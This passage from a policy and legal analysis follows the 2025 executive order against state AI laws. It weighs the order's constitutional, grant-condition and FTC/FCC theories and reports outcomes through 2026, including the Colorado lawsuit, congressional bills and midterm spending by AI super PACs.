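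Weissman also called the order "mostly bluster" and expected courts to defeat it, which would make it a poor return on a billion dollars. The American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, agreed in *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025) that the order could not wipe out enacted laws, and described it as an attempt to intimidate states with lawsuits and funding threats. Such threats could help the industry even if the government never won a case.

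### Public First

Leading the Future's main political opponent is Public First. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it in 2025 after Leading the Future launched. Public First is much smaller but has a similar structure, with a nonprofit, Public First Action, and separate super PACs for Democratic and Republican candidates. The nonprofit raised nearly $50 million, including $20 million from Anthropic, and hoped to reach $75 million during the 2026 midterms.

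Carson criticized the order in his other role, as president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In a statement published in MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, he predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts" and said venture capitalists had "cooked up" its reading of the Commerce Clause in the previous six months. The application to AI was recent, but the underlying doctrine is decades old.

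Carson also complained that the order attacked state safeguards "without any replacement at the federal level". This suggests that he might accept some preemption if a strong federal law came with it. Public First opposes the preemption of state AI laws. It wants more transparency from the companies that develop the most advanced AI, and export controls on advanced chips.

The network has not treated support for the order as disqualifying. In February 2026, two months after Blackburn endorsed the order, Public First ran an advertisement praising her work on children's online safety. It also spent $1.62 million supporting Foushee, who had condemned the order.

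### What the polls asked

Critics often said the public was on their side. CSIS cites a Gallup survey in which 80% of US adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% wanted it to prioritize developing AI "as quickly as possible". The question covered safety and speed but not who should write the rules, so someone who wanted a single strict national law would also be among the 80%.

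A poll by the progressive group Demand Progress addressed the dispute more directly. Its *Trump Keeps Trying to Disarm States* reports that large majorities of Democratic and independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to fight the effort to ban state AI laws. The group was campaigning against that ban, and the result it publicized leaves out Republicans. A question about whether Democrats should fight Trump measures party loyalty as well as opinions on AI. Neither poll shows whether Americans would prefer state laws to a federal law of similar strength.

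### Where the legal authority would come from

Legal critics note that an agency can preempt state law only with power that Congress has given it. The Brennan Center for Justice, a liberal legal institute, argues in *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) that the order creates no such power. Courts have also become less willing to let agencies find new powers in old statutes. The Supreme Court has ended Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Its major questions doctrine also requires agencies to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

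None of this makes the order itself unlawful. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) points out that the order does not claim to preempt anything. It tells officials to look for lawful grounds to sue and to withhold broadband money only as far as federal law allows. These limits are the order's best legal defence, but each lawsuit and funding decision still needs its own legal basis.

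Jipping and Malcolm (2025), legal scholars at the conservative Heritage Foundation, took a middle position in *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*. They thought the Task Force could properly challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate commerce or force companies to disclose information. They worried more about the order's vague words, such as "onerous" and "excessive", which could let the administration attack almost any state AI law. They called a national framework "possible, even laudable", depending on its details.

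### Interstate commerce and the pork case

The order's main constitutional argument is that some state AI laws violate the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this doctrine, a state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states, regulate conduct that takes place wholly outside its borders, or burden interstate commerce in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. The last rule is called the Pike test, after a 1970 Supreme Court case. Perault and Ramaswamy concede that few state AI proposals openly discriminate against outsiders, so their case depends on the other two rules.

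Both became harder to use after *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever the farm was. Producers said compliance would add more than $13, or 9.2%, to the cost of each pig, and between $290 million and $348 million in total. The Supreme Court upheld the law, holding that effects on farms in other states were not enough to invalidate it because many valid state laws influence business elsewhere.

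The justices split over the Pike test. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two others wanted to abandon it, partly because judges have no common scale for weighing animal welfare against money. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan wanted to keep it, but agreed with Gorsuch that the burden was too small to support the producers' claim, because producers could change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California or leave its market. The other four justices also wanted to keep the test, and thought the claim was plausible. The test therefore had the support of six justices, but a challenger now needs to show more than high compliance costs.

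Bullock concludes that the best-known state AI laws would probably survive. He argues that whether New York's RAISE Act makes people safer is a policy judgment for the state's legislature, and that the court in Pike distinguished safety laws from the cantaloupe rule in that case. Courts can still strike down safety laws, as the Supreme Court did in 1959 with a state's requirement for a particular kind of truck mudflap.

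The supporters' best answer to the pork case is that a company may be unable to keep an AI model out of a state. The version of the RAISE Act that Perault and Ramaswamy analysed covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A developer in Texas who released an open-source model could therefore become liable when somebody else used it in New York, and would have little way to prevent that use beyond forbidding it.

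This argument has support in *AIN Outlines Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, a memo that the industry group American Innovators Network commissioned from the law firm Arnold & Porter. The lawyers say that laws a company cannot escape by leaving a state, or by making a separate product for it, are among the best remaining targets for a Pike challenge. But they say a challenge is unlikely to succeed where a company can block users by location, and that the outcome for free, open-source models is uncertain. The strictest laws would not cover many of those models anyway. California's SB 53, for example, applies only to developers of very large models.

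The critics have the stronger case on AI services that companies run online. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* contrasts today's internet with that of *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, an early case where a federal court struck down a New York law on adult content because websites could not tell where their users were. Companies can now adjust their products by location. The Supreme Court considered such technical changes in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) when it upheld a Texas age-verification law. That was a free speech case, so it only indirectly supports the argument about commerce.

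A challenger also needs evidence that a law's costs clearly exceed its benefits. In April 2026, Andreessen Horowitz's own lawyers, Ramaswamy and Perault, acknowledged in *The Evidence Gap* that judges "almost never have the data" to compare the two well. This lack of data tends to favour the states, because the challenger has to prove that the burden is excessive. When the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law that month, its complaint relied on equal protection and did not mention the law's effects on other states, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

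### Conditions on grants

The Constitution gives Congress control of federal spending, so agencies may attach conditions to grants only if Congress has authorized them. The conditions must also be clear and related to the grant's purpose. Congress set a formula for dividing BEAD's broadband money among the states, and critics argue that the Commerce Department cannot withhold part of a state's share because of its AI law. Bullock estimates that more than $21 billion in non-deployment funds is at stake.

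In November 2025, states won a similar case against the Transportation Department, which had required them to help enforce immigration law as a condition of its grants. A federal court in Rhode Island found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

The government has better arguments over BEAD. Broadband Breakfast's *Legal Hurdles Await Trump's AI Executive Order* describes the government's likely theory, as explained by Brian McGrail, a Commerce Department adviser under President Biden. AI applications need fast connections, so state laws that hold back AI could reduce demand for the networks that BEAD pays for. The department could claim that its broad power to approve states' plans lets it consider those laws. McGrail thinks the claim falls short, and Bullock finds it hard to see how a transparency rule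 for AI companies would affect anyone's ability to build broadband.

But a state might struggle to get a court to decide the question. The BEAD statute exempts the programme's decisions from the law states normally use to challenge arbitrary agency action. In lawsuits brought under the statute, courts may overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that these limits do not protect an agency that exceeds its authority, but Bullock describes that exception as narrow. He concludes that "no one knows for sure" who would win.

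Other grants are even harder to assess. The federal government gives state and local governments about a trillion dollars a year, and agencies have discretion over more than a quarter of it. Some grant statutes may let agencies refuse money for almost any reason. Bullock thinks the funding threat is the part of the order most likely to influence state legislatures, because even a state that won in court could wait years for its money. Poorer, rural states would feel this pressure more than California or New York.

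### The FCC and FTC theories

The FCC's role is the hardest to defend legally. The Communications Act lets the agency regulate telecommunications services, which do not include AI. Even Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter of preemption whom Bullock quotes, called the attempt to extend the act to state AI laws "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

Federal law gives the FTC authority over deceptive business practices, including those of AI companies. The Yale Journal on Regulation raised the possibility that the executive branch could read existing statutes of this kind as preempting state laws. It would be difficult, though, to show that a state law requires deception. Under FTC precedents, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. Colorado's 2024 law, which covered only unlawful discrimination, did not order companies to produce false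 outputs. A company that adjusted its model's answers would not necessarily deceive customers if it told them about the change.

Bullock found no case in which the FTC had used its deception rule to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under Lina Khan, its chair in the Biden administration, the agency had used the same statute for nearly the opposite purpose, warning companies that selling or using racially biased algorithms could be unfair or deceptive.

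## What the order had achieved by December 2026

In its first year, the order led to a federal intervention against Colorado's AI law, a supporting brief against one of Minnesota's and a proposed policy statement from the FTC. Agencies missed three of the order's four fixed deadlines, and Congress passed no law to preempt state AI rules.

### The agencies' deadlines

According to S&P Global, the Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force in a memo of 9 January 2026, a day before the deadline. The next three tasks were due on 11 March. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, 2026) reported on 24 April that agencies had not completed or publicly announced them, and that the delay was raising doubts about how forcefully the administration could follow through.

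| Task | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Established on 9 January |
| Commerce evaluation of state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Not announced by 24 April |
| Notice on BEAD non-deployment funds | 11 March 2026 | Not announced by 24 April |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Proposed version published on 1 July |
| FCC proceeding | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws | Deadline not yet running on 24 April |
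| Proposal to Congress | None | Framework published in March 2026 |

Commerce's delay had the widest effect, because the funding bar and the FCC's deadline both depended on its list of onerous state laws. In the spring of 2026, when many state legislatures were in session, no state knew whether its laws would be on the list. That uncertainty may have deterred some legislators, but in June ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

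### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC published its statement sixteen weeks late. It appeared hours before a holiday weekend (Moriarty, 2026). The commissioners had approved it 2-0 as a proposal and took public comments until 31 July.

Most of the proposal concerns AI companies, not states. The FTC would treat a company as deceptive if it secretly steered its system's answers towards an ideological or other goal that users had not asked for and would not expect (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The FTC (2026) also says that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models", and calls such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

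That sentence only restates the rule of conflict preemption, so the FTC must still prove a conflict. The FTC's example was also outdated, because Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks earlier. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, described the rules at the centre of the federal campaign as "already repealed".

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) argued that the agency cannot preempt state laws when Congress has not done so, and that it would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also warned that the policy was so vague that officials could use it to informally pressure AI companies.

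The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, also doubted the preemption argument. It told the FTC that the established forms of implied preemption "fit poorly with the FTC Act" and that the agency's discussion of preemption was so short that it could mislead companies and courts. It suggested that the FTC might mean only that a company that deceives its customers cannot use compliance with a state law as a defense, in which case the state law would remain in force.

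### The Colorado lawsuit

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over the anti-discrimination law that Trump had singled out in the order. The Justice Department (2026) announced on 24 April that it was moving to join the case. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2026) called this the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the order.

The Task Force's part in the case is unclear. According to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), the department did not immediately say whether the suit was part of the work the order assigned. The department's announcement quotes the heads of the Civil Rights and Civil divisions and does not mention the Task Force.

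The department made two arguments under the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. It said that Colorado's law forced companies to discriminate because it required them to prevent unintended differences in outcomes between groups. It also objected to the law's exception for discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination". Neither argument would help much against California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk. A victory in Colorado would therefore not have tested the order's main constitutional theory, which was about interstate commerce.

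The court did not rule on either argument. On the day it moved to join the case, the department filed a joint motion with xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to pause the proceedings. In the motion, which StateScoop (2026) quotes, they noted that legislators might replace the law before their session ended in mid-May. Weiser did not intend to enforce the law, or any replacement, until the state had finished writing the detailed rules.

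Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado may not investigate or penalize violations until 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block enforcement while the case continues. According to Squire Patton Boggs, xAI must request that injunction within 28 days of Colorado adopting the final rules and may amend its complaint. The company could therefore redirect its lawsuit at the replacement law.

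Governor Polis signed that replacement on 14 May, so the duties Trump had objected to never took effect. The order probably contributed to this. Squire Patton Boggs attribute the effort to replace the law partly to pressure from the Trump administration, and the federal government had joined the lawsuit less than three weeks before Polis signed.

But Colorado had already postponed the law's start date to June 2026 before Trump issued the order. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that when the Justice Department joined the case, a reform bill was already expected within days. xAI had also sued without waiting for the government. Colorado might well have rewritten the law without the order, although perhaps later or less thoroughly.

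### Minnesota and the other states

The Justice Department took a smaller step in xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on fake nude images. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that in August the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the government give a court its views without becoming a party to the case. When Constantin reported on the filing on 20 August, a federal judge was still considering whether to block the ban.

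Both cases began with a lawsuit by the same company. Jenner & Block thought the Colorado intervention might encourage more challenges to state AI laws. If so, the order could have its greatest effect in court by adding federal support to companies' lawsuits, even if the Task Force rarely sues a state itself.

The laws that most concern developers of advanced AI remained law in the autumn. In October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reported that three states, California, New York and Illinois, had enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models.

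### Preemption in Congress

In March 2026, the White House published the legislative framework that section 8 of the order called for. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces a shift in the politics of AI to the following month, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Until then, he writes, Trump's officials had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and had mainly tried to preempt state safety laws.

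By the autumn the administration was supervising AI developers itself. In October it announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In November, Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* that the Justice Department had formed a second AI task force to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement and to work with Clayton's group, a very different job from that of the AI Litigation Task Force.

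On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, the first detailed bill to include preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would have blocked state regulation of AI development for three years and required the leading AI companies to open up their models. The preemption clause could have overridden all three state laws on advanced AI, according to DLA Piper (2026).

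Many of the order's critics had asked for federal safeguards in return for preemption. The draft came close to that exchange but satisfied few of them. A safety group told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Bullock considered the draft the best federal framework so far for the safety of advanced AI, but thought its preemption was so broad that it would do more harm than good as written.

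Obernolte and Trahan tried again on 23 July with the narrower FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. It covered only the most advanced models, and its requirements, which included independent audits and incident reports, varied with the size of the developer. In a summary cited in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors said uniform standards would avoid a patchwork of state rules. One supporter, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date. But in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the institute asked Congress not to preempt any state law until its federal replacement was ready.

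Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft. It included a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of these efforts had reached a vote in the full House by mid-September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the floor.

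Democrats still worried that Republicans would force a bill through between the November elections and the start of the new Congress. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) named two candidates, the FRONTIER Act and a reported bill by Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, which seemed far from a deal. Klobuchar had condemned Trump's order, so her talks with Thune suggest that at least some of its opponents would negotiate over federal rules.

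By early December the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on advanced AI: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff of California, and a draft SAFE AI Act from two Democrats and a Republican in the House. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. The article calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

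The shift partly reflects who wrote the bills. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version of the FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said the two were still talking. Republicans could still demand preemption in return for their votes. As written, though, the bills would do the opposite of what Leading the Future wanted, requiring companies to follow federal rules as well as any state law that went further.

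### The 2026 elections

Leading the Future had meanwhile tried to elect a Congress that would favour a national framework. Its largest campaign was against Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, in the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

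Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. His loss kept a prominent supporter of state regulation out of Congress, as the network had wanted, even though the network was heavily outspent. Other state legislators may have taken note. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not gain an obvious ally on preemption. The result also does not show that the advertisements decided the race.

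In the general election the network spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Its largest expense in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by Leading the Future or Public First lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites.

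Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". White (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, finding that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs won every safe race but spent most of their money in competitive races on losing candidates. The industries deny that they lost.

Leading the Future is modelled on the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose success rate depended heavily on the choice of races. A Fairshake spokesman cited victories in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Sherrod Brown, whom it had helped to unseat in 2024, returned to the Senate despite $64 million of spending by the industry.

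A donation to a candidate who is certain to win can buy goodwill from someone who will vote on AI bills, but it cannot change who sits in Congress. A high win rate in safe seats is therefore weak evidence that a network can punish its opponents.

The results are weaker evidence of what voters think of preemption. Democrats won control of Congress, and a national swing like that would have defeated some Republicans regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Data centres were the AI issue that stood out. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to them helped shape important races, and Stan notes that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But a voter who dislikes a nearby data centre may have no opinion on whether California or Congress should regulate AI models.

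The Democratic victory nevertheless makes the network's goal harder to reach. From January 2027 Democratic leaders will decide which bills come to a vote, and many in their party condemned the order. Trahan's work with Obernolte shows that some Democrats will consider preemption, but probably only with federal rules stricter than the order's "minimally burdensome" standard suggests. The network also enters the next election cycle with just over $20 million, far less than it had at its launch.

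### OpenAI's route through the states

While the network campaigned for a federal law, OpenAI was also pursuing state legislation. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, called the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism". Under this approach, the states act first instead of Congress, and if enough of them pass similar laws, companies get something close to a national standard without federal legislation.

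This approach shares the network's aim of uniform rules and fits its support for New York's revised RAISE Act. But only preemption would stop a legislature from adding a stricter rule the following year. If states passed matching laws, Congress could also have less reason to preempt them.

Some of OpenAI's other requests seem at odds with Leading the Future's support for the order. The company asked California to toughen a law it had once fought, and it asked Congress for mandatory federal rules. In an article on OpenAI's lobbying, Stan argues that these positions are consistent because the company cares about "who holds the pen", meaning influence over the drafting, wherever it happens. A simpler explanation for some of the tension is that Leading the Future is not an arm of OpenAI. The Brockmans help to fund it, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in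 politics was clearly not working.
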